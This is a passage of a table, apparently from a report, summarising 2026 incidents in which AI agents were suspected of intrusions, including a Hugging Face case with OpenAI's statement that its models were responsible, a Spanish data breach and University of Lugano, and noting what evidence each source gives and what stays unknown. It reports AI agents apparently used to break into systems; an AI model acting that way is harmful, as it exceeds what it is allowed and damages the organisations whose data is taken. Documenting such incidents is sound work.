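| Victim's logs, later joined by the AI company's records | Hugging Face, 2026 (Hugging Face, Fatimah) | An analysis of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI's statement that its models were responsible | Very little about whether an agent was involved |
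| Victim's report to an authority | Spanish data breach, 2026 (Markovic) | An outline of the agent's steps | Whether the victim was right, since the authority had not finished its analysis |
| Victim's logs | University of Lugano, 2026 | Simultaneous access to all files | Whether the intruder used an agent or a script |
| Not disclosed | Other Swiss cases, 2026 (NCSC) | None for any single case | Who identified the agents, and how |
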